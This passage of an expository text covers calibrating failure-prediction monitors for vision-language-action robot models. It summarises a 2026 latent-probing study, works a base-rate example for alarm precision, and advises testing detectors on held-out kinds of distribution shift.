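Alarms need calibration as well. Podolinsky, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing*, trained a monitor on a robot model's internal activity before failures. They chose its threshold to meet targets for both the maximum rate of false alarms and the minimum share of failures caught in time. When the calibration data could not support both targets, the procedure returned no threshold, which happened in 4 to 7 of 14 runs,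 depending on the targets.

On new episodes of familiar tasks, the new method met both targets in every run for which it gave a threshold. On unfamiliar tasks, it met the false-alarm target in 40% to 86% of such runs. Two earlier calibration methods met that target in at most 21% of runs, but they always gave a threshold, so their figures include the difficult runs for which the new method gave none. The guarantee requires calibration and test episodes to come from the same process, and a distributional shift violates that requirement.

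Operators also need to know how common failures are. Suppose a monitor catches 90% of failures and gives a false alarm in 10% of successful episodes. If half of all episodes fail, 90% of its alarms are correct. If only 5% fail, the share is

0.05 × 0.9 / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.1) = 32%

A monitor tested on tasks chosen for their many failures can therefore seem much more reliable than it will be in ordinary use.

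The drop from 0.972 to 0.689 for OpenVLA shows why testers should hold out whole kinds of shift, not just some episodes of each. They could measure losses under changes of lighting, background and camera position by having people score the runs, then fit the relation between proxy and loss on two of these and predict the third. The set should also include harmless changes that look dramatic, such as a person by the table, and harmful ones that look ordinary, such as a delayed image. If every unusual image in the set comes with a failure, a detector that measures only novelty will appear to predict loss.
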